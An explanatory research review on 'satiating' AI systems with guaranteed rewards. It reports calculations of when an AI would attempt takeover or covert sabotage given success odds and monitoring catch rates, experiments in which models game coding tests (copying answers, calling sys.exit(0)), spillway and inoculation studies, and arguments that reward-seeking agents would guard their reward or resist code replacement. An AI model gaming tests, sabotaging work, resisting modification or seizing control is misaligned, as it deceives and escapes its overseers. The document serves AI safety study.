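Let *c* be the AI's confidence that the developers will pay, and *p* its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed. If both a failed takeover and a broken promise leave it with the neutral outcome, its options are worth

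- cooperating: *c* × 0.99
- trying to take over: *p* × 1

It therefore prefers to cooperate as long as *p* is below 0.99 × *c*. If the AI is 90% sure it will get what it was promised, the threshold is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was at least 89%. If it is 30% sure, the threshold falls to 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.30.

Trust matters much more here than the size of the reward. Raising the satiation level from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the sceptical AI's threshold only from 0.27 to 0.30, whereas raising its confidence from 30% to 90% triples it. The AI may have good reasons for doubt, since developers can plant false beliefs in it. The formula values a broken promise at zero, which is a little too low. If unrewarded work still earned the AI an ordinary score worth 0.4, cooperating at 30% confidence would be worth 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.58.

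A takeover is worth only 1 in this calculation because the AI has only cheap wants, so running the world would give it no more than a full score. An AI that also had an expensive want might rebel at much lower odds of success, and it could hide that want throughout the procedure.

The condition also depends on what the AI believes its chances are. An AI with a 10% chance of success that thinks it has a 95% chance will still try. Mallen worries about this because today's models often confidently attempt problems that are too hard for them. The procedure might not reveal such overconfidence, because the AI is given the exact odds of a lottery and never has to judge its own abilities.

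For a vastly superhuman AI, *p* could be close to 1 and above any threshold the developers could set. Redwood Research expects that at some point taking over would become the most reliable way for such an AI to get what it wants, even if people were willing to provide it. Mallen therefore proposes satiation only for the period when AIs can do important work but couldn't plausibly overpower their developers.

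### Asking Claude what it wants

Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 through the ordinary chat interface. Each prompt included a draft of the proposal and asked how the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution. Claude could also choose between a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

In one trial Mallen capped the cheap thing at $50, and later realised that this made the donation at least as good as the gamble whatever Claude wanted. Claude chose the donation, but said it did so because it seemed the right thing to do, not because it had a lasting desire for money or reward. In the other trial Mallen raised the cap to $60, which made the gamble worth $54 on average, more than the $50 donation but less than the $55 Claude could earn with a good answer. Claude refused to choose, saying that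 picking a charity would only be guessing at what a helpful AI would say. It answered the history question in both trials, and Mallen paid the $55 from the first to charity.

Claude may have denied having cheap wants because it has none, or because it thought admitting to them would look bad. A summary of its reasoning includes "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which Mallen takes as a sign that Claude considered such a want unwelcome. A model that had learned in training to disclaim preferences would give much the same denial.

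The offer was also a poor test of the want that matters most, which is the want for high scores in training. A chat user can donate money and praise an answer but can't give Claude a reward in training, so neither option would have satisfied that want if Claude had it. Mallen also made only two offers and didn't adjust the payment to find the point where Claude was indifferent between the options. The full procedure, which only a developer could run, is meant to rely on many real choices in the AI's normal work, partly so that it doesn't depend on what the AI knows or admits about itself.

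### Less effort or more honest work

People who commented on drafts of the proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still be useful. According to Mallen, some could hardly imagine why it wouldn't be, while others thought satiation would almost certainly fail because the AI would no longer be useful.

In theory, a small bonus is enough to motivate good work. Suppose an AI gets 0.99 for cooperating and up to 0.01 more for the quality of its work. It still does best by working as well as it can, because that is the only way to get the full 0.01. But this ignores any dislike of effort. Improving a piece of work from a score of 0.6 to 0.9 gains an unsatiated AI 0.3 and a satiated one 0.003. If the extra effort subtracts 0.02, the unsatiated AI does the work and the satiated one stops. Mallen gives the example of a model whose code has just failed its tests for the tenth time.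 The prospect of reward may be what kept it trying.

Training may also have balanced several drives against one another, so that removing one disrupts the others. Mallen thinks a little extra training could restore the AI's performance, but it might also teach the AI to want more than it is given.

Mallen argues that if satiation does make an AI lazy, there was probably less danger to begin with. A pure reward-seeker would keep pursuing even the last hundredth of the available reward, so an AI that doesn't may not want reward single-mindedly enough to take over for it. However, an AI that wants reward and also dislikes effort could be dangerous while it lacks reward and idle once it has it. Its idleness would then show that satiation had worked, not that the AI had posed little danger to begin with.

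*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a reason to distrust the theoretical argument for tiny bonuses. Simple agents were trained to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. They earned a reward for finishing and smaller rewards for relieving three "needs" that grew over time. They could relieve these needs by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and some agents also had a button that reset every need to zero. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

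These agents were not choosing the more rewarding option. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total drive is the sum of the squares:

0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

The reward for any step is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, so an agent can't get more than 0.75 from relief, however often it presses. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that in every one, an agent could get more than this by finishing the task. The best plan found was to press the button once or twice and still reach the goal. The agents never learned to do that and kept acting almost at random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press they learned the task in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 left 17 of 20 runs unsolved.

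So even when the best available plan includes the work, an agent with easy access to satisfaction may not learn to do the work. These agents were tiny and learned from scratch, while Mallen proposes satisfying a model that has already learned its job. The result is more a reason not to satisfy an AI during training than evidence that a trained one would stop working.

The argument that a satisfied AI would do better work depends on tasks whose results people can't check. Mallen compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog obedient while the trainer is watching and controls all the food, but a well-fed dog may be more helpful when it is out of sight or has found food elsewhere. Developers are like the absent trainer when they ask an AI for a long piece of safety research that nobody has time to follow closely, because an AI that wants a good grade will give them something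 that looks like good research, whether or not it is.

Redwood Research calls this "Potemkin work", after the fake villages, and considers it perhaps the biggest drawback of AIs that seek high scores. It expects the problem to harm safety research more than research on making AI more capable. A company can test a new training method by checking whether it improves performance, but has no comparable test for a plan to keep a future AI under control.

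For such tasks, Mallen would consider dropping the bonus. A bonus motivates the AI to try, but it also makes the AI think about what a grader will notice. Without one, the AI gains nothing by impressing anyone and can act on its other motives. If it mostly wants to help, its work should become more honest, even where nobody can check it, but if it mostly wants something else, it is free to pursue that instead.

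The main reason for accepting the loss of effort is the gain in honesty on tasks developers can't grade. They can't measure that gain, though they can measure the loss on tasks they can grade. Mallen sees little reason why satiation would hurt work on the ungraded tasks if it doesn't hurt work on the graded ones, unless the AI deliberately underperforms where nobody will notice.

### The spillway

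An AI's score-gaming may also have no single want behind it. The AI may have learned a few dozen tricks that were rewarded in training, and use each one when a situation resembles the one where it learned it. Promising this AI a full score would not stop the tricks, just as it would not stop the robot that put its gripper in front of the camera out of habit.

In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Woodruff and Mallen propose giving the AI a simple, harmless desire to score well on the current task before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning teaches useful skills, but faulty rewards also push the model towards bad motives. The desire to score well is meant to absorb that pressure, much as a dam's spillway safely releases excess water. If this desire is already prominent when the model first games a test,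 training may strengthen it instead of something worse, such as a desire for power.

Developers would design the desire so they could satisfy it later. The model would care about the score its work earns under the developers' current rules, not about a number stored in a computer. Redwood Research compares this to a student who takes pride in meeting the teacher's criteria even if the teacher writes down the wrong grade. The highest score would be 1, and nothing would be better than that. The model would believe its developers when they described the rules, ignore anyone else who offered it a score, and not care about scores on later tasks.

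During training, the real reward function would determine the model's score. After release, the developers would change the rules so that every honest attempt scores 1, and they would tell the model about the change. If the model were then given a program it couldn't fix, it should reason that cheating would gain it nothing, try to fix the program anyway, and admit it if it failed.

A guaranteed score would not stop a trick that the model has learned as a reflex. For example, a well-known way to game a programming test is to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program early and reports success. A model that tends to write that line whenever tests fail will write it whether or not its score is guaranteed. Redwood Research hopes that training will be less likely to build such reflexes if the model has a prominent desire for score, and notes that developers can spot them fairly easily and train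 them away. Developers could also reverse the reward on a few tasks and truthfully tell the model so. A model acting on reflex would lose reward on those tasks because, unlike a model that read the notice, it would not change its behaviour.

A spillway could also make matters worse. A model exposed to a lot of information about scoring may start gaming its tests sooner and more often. It may learn to use its best skills only when pursuing a score, and so lose them when it is satisfied. A single desire that covers every task also allows better planning than a collection of reflexes, which is a disadvantage if the model plans something harmful.

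Some members of the team that measured reward-seeking in o3 argue in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* that the desire for reward is hard to train out of a capable model, because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. That would be a reason to want an outlet of this sort. They also think today's models probably seek reward for its own sake, though their measurements can't confirm this.

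### Permission to cheat

Developers already use a simpler method, inoculation prompting, against the same problem. They tell the model during training that gaming the task is allowed, then remove this permission when training ends. If the model cheats because it was told it could, training is less likely to make it cheat in general.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), prompts tended to work better the more they made an untrained model cheat, with a correlation of 0.60 on a coding task. This fits the explanation, since a prompt that already produces the cheating leaves less for training to add. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt pointed it out, and almost never once the researchers removed that instruction.

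Results in reinforcement learning are less consistent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method gave only partial protection, and reports that Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research points out that Opus 4.6 still games impossible tasks. One possible reason is that a prompt that always permits cheating gives the model no new information, so training may favour a model that ignores the prompt and cheats everywhere. The spillway is supposed to help because it changes the model's motivations before training starts.

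### The first spillway experiments

Redwood Research published its first results on 1 May 2026 in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Slocum and colleagues had implanted false beliefs, and prepared it in two stages.

They first finetuned it on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, an invented AI from an invented company. The documents say that PRISM-4 has a mild desire for a score of 1, and that its makers are comfortable with this and always grant the score after release. The training data combined about 5.2 million tokens of this text with 14.4 million tokens of ordinary web pages and a small amount of material describing two ways to game a test.

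Then came what the researchers call a warm-start. They trained the model on 200 programming problems with faulty tests, together with examples of how PRISM-4 would respond when its desire was unsatisfied. In one problem, a program has to count the consonants in "helLo world", and the tests demand both 7 and 8. The model in the example works out that 7 is correct, notes that an honest program would score 0, and decides to write in the expected answers. (This couldn't pass either, since the same input would need two different outputs. The researchers mainly wanted to teach the reasoning.)

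The reinforcement learning used 93 harder problems, each with one test whose expected answer was off by one. A correct program therefore failed, but the prompt listed every test, so the model could pass by copying the answers. Throughout training, the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was PRISM-4 and unsatiated. They then gave it ten new problems and told it that it was satiated.

| Preparation | What the prompt said during reinforcement learning | Gaming on new problems afterwards |
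|---|---|---|
| Documents and warm-start | The model is unsatiated | About 10%, when told it is satiated |
| Documents only | The model is unsatiated | About 100%, when told it is satiated |
| None | The model should game the tests, with no method given | About 50% |
| None | The model should game the tests by copying in the answers | About 0% |

When told it was unsatiated, the warm-started model gamed about 40% of problems before reinforcement learning and close to 100% by the end. At that point, the promise of a score was associated with a drop in gaming to about 10%. Without the warm-start, the documents had no useful effect, even though they described exactly how a satiated PRISM-4 should behave.

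*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* warns that the comparison with inoculation prompting is unfair to inoculation, because only the spillway models had any preparation. The 50% figure is also unreliable. In one of two runs with a general "please hack" prompt, gaming on new problems fell to zero for unknown reasons, so an average near 50% could combine one run with almost constant gaming and one with none. The specific prompt beat the spillway, but it requires developers to know in advance how the model will cheat, and then they could often just filter the cheating out. The warm-start also benefited from this knowledge, since its examples used the trick that the model would later need.

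The experiments also don't show whether satisfied models work less hard. Every training problem was faulty, so the model had nothing useful to learn, and leaving it untrained would have given the best result. The researchers list this as a question for larger experiments and suggest training mostly satisfied models to do well on easily checked tasks, by truthfully promising them at least 0.99 and making the remaining 0.01 depend on their work.

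### A want or a switch

The drop to 10% would support satiation if the model stopped gaming because it had the score it wanted. But it might instead have learned to game whenever its prompt contained the word "unsatiated". Commenters on *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* raised this possibility. One proposed repeating the experiment with two unrelated phrases in place of the messages about satiation. Another wanted to see training and test prompts that differ by only a few words. If the unrelated phrases worked as well, the promise of a score would not explain the drop.

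Some of the results favour the switch explanation. The unsatiated model still gamed simple problems with correct tests, although an honest program would have earned the same score. A model that wanted both the score and to help would have written the honest program. The researchers attribute the gaming to the warm-start, in which the unsatiated model always cheats. In the consonant example, the model also says that it would write a correct solution if it were satiated, so it may have learned the rule from the text. Ordinary Llama didn't game these problems by default, so the trained model may have returned to its old behaviour when the prompt changed.

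The researchers consider a related explanation, that reinforcement learning had less to change because the warm-start had already raised gaming in the unsatiated condition to 40%, and so perhaps less spilled over into the satiated condition. That fits most of their 95 runs, but they picked out six where gaming in the two conditions moved in opposite directions.

Research on inoculation has run into the same difficulty. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that part of the method's benefit comes from having any fixed prompt in training, regardless of its content. It also cites a finding that sentences worded like an inoculation prompt can trigger bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. "You are satiated" and "you are unsatiated" are worded similarly, so a model that responds to wording rather than meaning could start gaming just when its developers tell it that it has no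 need to.

Teaching a model the want through documents can also go wrong. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes training the model Kimi K2.5 on documents saying that it would lose its abilities if it scored too well on a test. The researchers expected it to hold back on purpose, but it sometimes concluded that it had already lost its abilities, and did badly because it thought it wasn't clever enough.

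Researchers could tell the spillway model that it will score 0 whatever it does. This could help show whether a promised high score satisfies a want or just triggers a learned response to stop gaming tests. A model that games tests to raise its score should stop whenever its score is fixed, even at 0, because gaming can no longer change it. If the model kept gaming, it would not be acting on the want researchers had tried to give it. If it stopped, it would at least be responding to what its actions could achieve, but it would still have a reason to seize control of the scoring. Only a high guaranteed score would remove that reason.

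## What an AI does after it is satisfied

A guaranteed score removes an AI's reason to seize control of the scoring only while the AI expects the guarantee to last. If it doubts that, it may start protecting the score instead of working for it. This would violate the third premise of pacification, that no other aim takes over once the AI believes it has what it wanted. The premise would also fail if the AI had other unmet goals, or if it adopted a new one just because it was still running.

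### Guarding the reward

The delusion box lets Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent set its own reward to 1 at every step. At first nothing can harm the agent, so it loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by making its code part of its surroundings, so that either the agent or its surroundings can rewrite that code.

They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 at every other step. They argue that the reward seeker behaves just like it. While the reward seeker's code is intact, it keeps the box set to 1 and gets full reward. If something replaces the code, the new code sets the box differently and the reward falls. Both agents therefore get their full score at exactly the same steps, and since they look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

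The argument relies on some special assumptions:

- The code can change into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The box can change the reward but lets true information through, so the agent can still see a threat coming.
- The agent already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau think an agent that has to learn this would end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

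Because the only alternative to the agent's current code is the simpleton, the agent loses its reward if its code changes at all. If the replacement also kept the box at 1, the agent would have no reason to resist. Developers who want to keep modifying a satisfied AI might therefore promise that its reward will continue after each change.

If a change does end the reward, satisfying the agent makes survival more valuable to it. Suppose it looks 1,000 steps ahead, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone replaces its code for good. With the box set to 1, it can expect about 632 units of reward. Cutting the risk to 1 in 10,000 would raise that to about 952, so protecting itself is worth 320 units. An agent that earned 0.5 a step from honest work would gain only 160 from the same protection and, unlike the satisfied agent, would have to take time off work to build its defences.

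An agent can want to survive without being violent. Ring and Orseau suggest that their goal seeker might look for a safe state before it uses the box, and could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A survival agent may also be timid. In one of their examples, the surroundings delete the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it wouldn't notice if the danger passed.

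### A fortress around the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne drew a more alarming conclusion in 2022. They explain it in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* with a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and gets it as a reward. At first it can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera records, so it puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the paper. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever.

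An AI satisfied by covering its camera would never finish protecting that camera, because it could always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. A powerful enough AI would leave people with no energy to live on. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the AI to a heroin addict, except that its habit doesn't impair its thinking. The AI would still plan well, and it might eliminate anyone who could uncover its camera.

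If this is right, a wireheading AI would remain active, contrary to what some people hope. The danger could also start before the AI wireheads. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an AI that expects to be able to tamper with its reward one day has a reason to preserve itself and deceive people until it can do so safely.

The argument applies only to an agent that cares about reward far into the future. An agent that cares only about today's reward needs to protect it only until the end of the day. Cohen and Hutter's own design for an agent in a sealed room puts a similar cut-off on the rewards the agent cares about. The article in The Conversation suggests a possible ban on agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

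Seizing resources also makes sense for the agent only if it is likely enough to win. Suppose its camera has a 99% chance of staying safe if the agent does nothing. Seizing the energy supply would raise this to 99.99%, but the attempt has a 5% chance of failing, in which case the agent loses everything. Making the attempt therefore gives the camera a 0.95 × 0.9999, or about 95%, chance of staying safe, so the agent is better off doing nothing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explicitly assume that an advanced enough agent would beat humans.

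Turner's doubt about whether trained systems want reward at all applies here too. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this doubt. It counts equally against applying Ring and Orseau's result to trained systems, since their agent maximises reward by definition. The o3 experiments suggest that some models do pursue what their grader rewards, but they measured how models try to earn a score, not whether models guard a score they already have.

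In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument that doesn't depend on reward. If the AI wanted to defend the red car until the end of time, it would have a use for all the matter in the universe, in case aliens turned up in millions of years. (An AI that only wants the car to become red once has nothing to defend after the car is painted.) Even an AI content with a single solar system might see people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI.

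The more convincing a staged success is, the harder it might be to maintain, because the AI would guard it against the people maintaining it. An AI that wants to keep the car red would protect whatever it believes is the red car, even a decoy. If somebody came at night to touch up the decoy's paint or replace the memory card in the doctored camera, the AI would take them for a vandal.

### Wants that are left over

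Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could be insatiable even if most of its wants were satiable. A person who has enough oxygen can still want to make the world better, and may never run out of ways to do it. If an AI has many complicated wants, just one that it can't fully satisfy would give it a use for the rest of the universe's resources.

This is correct for ideal agents. Suppose an AI's utility is the sum of two scores, one for the car being red, which can't exceed 0.9, and one for factories, which rises with each factory built. Once the car is red, every plan that leaves it alone gets 0.9 for the first score. The AI then ranks those plans by how many factories they produce, however little it cares about factories.

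This could harm people even if the AI isn't hostile to them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many humans care about them and few wish them harm, because humans want the land and wood in their habitat. The abundant resources in space wouldn't protect people, because an AI could take those and the Earth's as well.

Mallen considers a simplified AI whose motivations are 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitiously misaligned. If developers satisfy the first part, only the ambitious part gives the AI anything more to pursue, so it is in effect 100% ambitious. But Mallen adds that the AI would still hate to lose what developers gave it, so it would be much more afraid of getting caught than an AI that had been entirely ambitious all along.

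The size of this effect depends on what the AI could lose. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, and the AI trusts the developers completely.

| The AI's situation | Worth of cooperating | Worth of a failed takeover | Attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ambitious wants, all unmet | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 90/10, cheap wants half met | 0.45 | 0 | 45% |
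| 90/10, cheap wants fully met, payment stops if caught | 0.90 | 0 | 90% |
| 90/10, cheap wants met for good | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% |

In the last row, the AI keeps its 0.90 whatever happens, so it can pursue its ambition without risking it. An AI that wanted the car to become red once, and is certain that it did, is in this position because nobody can undo a past success.

One insatiable want is therefore enough to keep an AI interested in more resources, but the AI will try to take them only if the want is strong enough to justify the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, which might well have better than a 90% chance of success, while Mallen is writing about AIs that couldn't plausibly overpower their developers, for which 90% would be hard to reach.

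Smaller acts of sabotage have a lower bar. Suppose that one such act would raise the chance that the 90/10 AI eventually achieves its ambition by *d*, and has a chance *q* of getting it caught and costing it its payment. If the AI ignores any effect of getting caught on its ambition, the act is worthwhile when

0.1 × *d* > 0.9 × *q*

or *d* > 9*q*. If the developers catch one such act in ten, even an act that raised the chance by 89 percentage points wouldn't be worth it. If they catch one in a thousand, a gain of one percentage point is enough. Payment makes the AI cautious, but how much this restrains it depends on how well people monitor it.

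Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants can also free it to pursue its other ones. Mallen compares this to a government that feeds people who are fundamentally opposed to it, giving them more time and energy to organise a rebellion. An AI might quietly do bad safety research once it no longer cares much about getting a low score for it.

The leftover want may equally be a wish to help. Seeking power is more likely to look like subversion than helping is, and an AI that subverted its developers would lose what the deal gives it, so the deal somewhat favours helpful motives over dangerous ones. But developers would need evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is harder to get than evidence that one of them is. Mallen warns that a successful deal could mislead developers. They might see an AI behave oddly in an audit, find an easily satisfied want that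 could explain the behaviour, and stop looking for a worse one.

### When the payment stops satisfying

A satisfied AI may not stay satisfied if its developers keep training it. They would have a reason to do so, because a satisfied AI may put in less effort. Mallen worries that training it to try harder could lead to "hedonic adaptation", in which the AI either stops being satisfied by anything its developers can easily give it or cares much less about losing what it has already been given.

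In Mallen's example, getting caught starts out 50 times as bad for the AI as taking over would be good, so the AI attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50/51, or about 98%. Training then rewards it for caring about the small bonus it can earn by doing well, and it focuses more on the possibility of gaining more. With the payment unchanged, the threshold would fall to 5/6, or about 83%, if getting caught became only five times as bad as taking over was good, and to 50% if the two became equal.

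Developers could change what they give the AI, during training or afterwards. That would help if the AI had exchanged one easily satisfied want for another, but not if nothing they could easily give would satisfy it any more. Mallen raises the possibility that satisfying an AI fundamentally conflicts with getting it to work hard, because it may have to want the next gain badly to put in the effort. The problem is worse if an AI cares about how training changes it, because its developers may then be unable to satisfy it while training it to be more useful.

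Mallen gives no experimental evidence for adaptation. Developers could test for it by repeating the offers they used to set the payment, before and after a round of training, and checking whether the AI requires a larger payment afterward.

### After the last rewarded step

An AI with no unmet wants and nothing to guard might still find something new to do. Its training does little to shape what it does at that point. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard setup for language-model agents, in which an agent gets a task, acts for a limited number of steps, and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Training runs usually end at success, so no reward depends on what the agent would have done next. If every run of the painting robot ended when the last coat went on, the robot was never trained to put down the spray gun afterward.

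Outside training, the software normally stops the agent too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 frameworks for building agents. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic end the run when the model answers without calling another tool. Others require the model to call a special tool to signal that it has finished. So an agent usually stops because the model has produced output that ends the run, and if it never does, a limit on the number of turns stops it.

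Models sometimes fail to produce that output. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "termination miss" for cases where an agent gives its final answer and then carries on reasoning or using tools, and classes this as a failure to recognise that the task is complete. In other cases the software is at fault. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 flaws, in 47 projects, that could let an agent run without limit. One program would keep calling the model for as long as the model's output included requests for web searches. An agent stuck in this loop has no new aim, though it might look insatiable from outside. A cap on the number of searches would stop it.

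### Agents left without a task

Several experiments have left agents running with nothing in particular to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's output at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The models could store memories and send messages to a human operator. They fell into three patterns:

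- **Projects (7 runs):** the model set itself a task and worked on it for several cycles. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs went this way. In one, o3 invented an algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code in its head.
- **Experiments on itself (4 runs):** Gemini, for example, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery.
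- **Philosophy about itself (7 runs):** all three Opus runs went this way, including one that moved from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness.

None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. That is mildly reassuring about protection, though the agents had few ways to do either. Their activity is weak evidence of restlessness, because the instructions described the model as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The software also restarted it after every response, so it had no way to finish. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data.

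Agents that could finish behaved quite differently. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, the files of a simulated public service, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. In 1,800 runs, the prompt set no task. The models could end a run at any time, and otherwise it stopped after 50 turns or at a time limit. In 80.3% of these runs, the model wrote nothing and continued until it reached a limit. In only 18.7% did it produce a document or a task of its own choosing, and in 32.4% it said that it needed an instruction.

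These models stayed active, mostly reading files, and over the whole experiment they spent more than a quarter of all turns on files they had already read. In one run, Mistral Small was still rereading the first file on turn 50, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. Another 600 runs did include a task, which was to write a short summary of the files. In one of them DeepSeek-V3 finished in three turns, while Llama 3.1 8B rewrote its summary for all fifty. Llama's run comes closest to showing an agent that keeps going after success, but it seems to have been repeating the same task rather than pursuing a new goal.

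A stronger model did much more with its free time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents for 30 hours each on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents built towers, went bowling with the rock and tested how far they could throw things. The island and each agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. One agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

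A file in the agents' workspace described them as curious and easily bored, and an automatic message prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Some still took breaks. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, one agent said it was resting and answered several of these messages with just a full stop. With the same kind of set-up, Opus scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on measures of playful behaviour, so the idleness of older and smaller models may not be a good guide to how newer ones behave.

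Play also made the agents more capable. When Cloos and colleagues later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, they placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents without the 30 hours of notes. Six had discovered that they could throw a block much higher in mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know was possible. A satisfied AI that played like this could get better at things its developers had never asked it to learn.

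Some of these agents did have new goals, in the modest sense that they chose a project, planned it and returned to it. Repetition alone doesn't explain o3's ant algorithm or 25 different drawings. But Cloos and colleagues describe the island agents as holding their goals lightly, and neither they nor Szeider report an agent that fought to keep a project going. In both experiments, something outside the model kept prompting it to act.

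These agents also had no task to begin with, which may be a poor substitute for having just achieved a goal. A closer test would let an agent finish a task it was trained to pursue, leave it running without prompting it to continue, and give it an easy way to get more computing power or delay its shutdown. Going back to rereading its files would be a habit, while taking the computing power to keep a new project running would mean that it had found a new goal.

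## Staged success or honest payment

Suppose an AI does settle down once it believes its car is red, and pursues nothing new. Its developers could bring this about by painting the car or by faking the paint job. Under the fourth premise, the deception's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and if people could also satisfy the AI honestly, the deception must be better than doing that.

One argument implies that faking a payment to an AI is always better for the company than making a real one. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, introduces it with a story. A safety team suspects that its company's AI is misaligned and proposes a deal in which the AI will get equity in the company if a panel of judges decides in ten years that it followed its instructions. A colleague asks why they should hand over any equity. The company controls what the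 AI observes, the colleague says, so it could show the AI forged contracts and train it on synthetic documents about similar deals that the company had honoured. The AI would work just as well, and the company would keep the equity.

The argument has four premises:

1. For every honest deal, there is a deceptive alternative that the AI can't tell apart from it.
2. Because the AI can't tell them apart, it behaves the same way under both.
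3. The deceptive alternative costs less.
4. If developers can get the same behaviour for less, they should.

It follows that an honest deal is never the developers' best strategy. But the post adds that faking a deal also fails if the AI can follow this reasoning and believes that its developers are rational. The AI will then conclude that every offer is fake, and behave no better than if nobody had offered it anything.

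The corollary also threatens staged success. A perfect fake is no more convincing than a real paint job, and an AI that thinks rational developers would choose the fake has reason to doubt any red car they show it. In the calculations about satiation, low confidence of this kind weakened the AI's reason to cooperate more than any other factor.

However, the corollary depends on the third premise. If the AI knows that painting a car costs less than convincingly faking a painted one, it should expect a rational developer to paint it. The same reasoning that makes the AI distrust an offer of equity then gives it a reason to believe the car was really painted.

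### Objections to the premises

In theory, developers can forge almost anything an AI sees. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, points out that a foundation's website could be a page the company made up, and a signed contract could be a forged PDF. Readers who commented on the LessWrong post mostly doubted that people could do this well enough in practice. One cites a test scenario from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a user asks the model to go through an inbox and read "the new unread emails". The word "the" made the scenario suspicious, apparently because it refers to particular emails that nobody had mentioned. The person who wrote the scenario didn't notice because they had no real inbox to deal with. Similarly, somebody who has never set up an equity agreement doesn't know which details a real one would contain.

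An AI could also ask for evidence that is hard to forge. Another reader suggests that it might ask a particular outsider, whose writing style it knows from its training data, to broker the deal. To fake this, the company would have to imitate that person well enough to match what the AI already knows.

How easily a company can forge such evidence depends on how it uses the AI. The discussion below *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, distinguishes tight deployments, in which the company filters and rewrites all the AI's inputs and outputs, from loose ones, in which the AI moves freely around the internet. In a tight deployment, the company may have too much control for the AI to believe any promise. In a loose one, faking a deal could mean faking a video call with someone the AI trusts, which is much harder than faking an email. But a loose deployment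 also makes the AI harder to monitor, so an honest promise is least convincing in the arrangement that is safest for people.

One commenter calls the second premise a restatement of the first. That is true if the developers deceive the AI only by showing it false evidence, but not if they use finetuning, which changes the AI itself. Models finetuned on a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, so an AI may behave differently because of an implanted belief even if it can't tell that belief from a real one.

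The third premise compares the price of a fake with the price of the real thing but leaves out the cost of getting caught. A commenter asks what it would cost the company if the AI detected the lie and secretly spoiled its work. Suppose that respraying the car costs $2,000 and a convincing fake costs $500. If discovery would cost the company $1 million, the fake is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below

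($2,000 − $500) / $1,000,000 = 0.0015

or 0.15%. With equity worth $100 million, a fake costing $1 million and a loss of $1 billion on discovery, the company could accept a chance of up to 9.9%. The larger the payment, the more tempting the fake.

A promise is also easier to fake than a success. The AI in the story expects its equity in ten years, so the company only has to forge paperwork. Staging a success saves little when the goal is small, such as the car, and may be impossible when the goal is as large as ending all disease.

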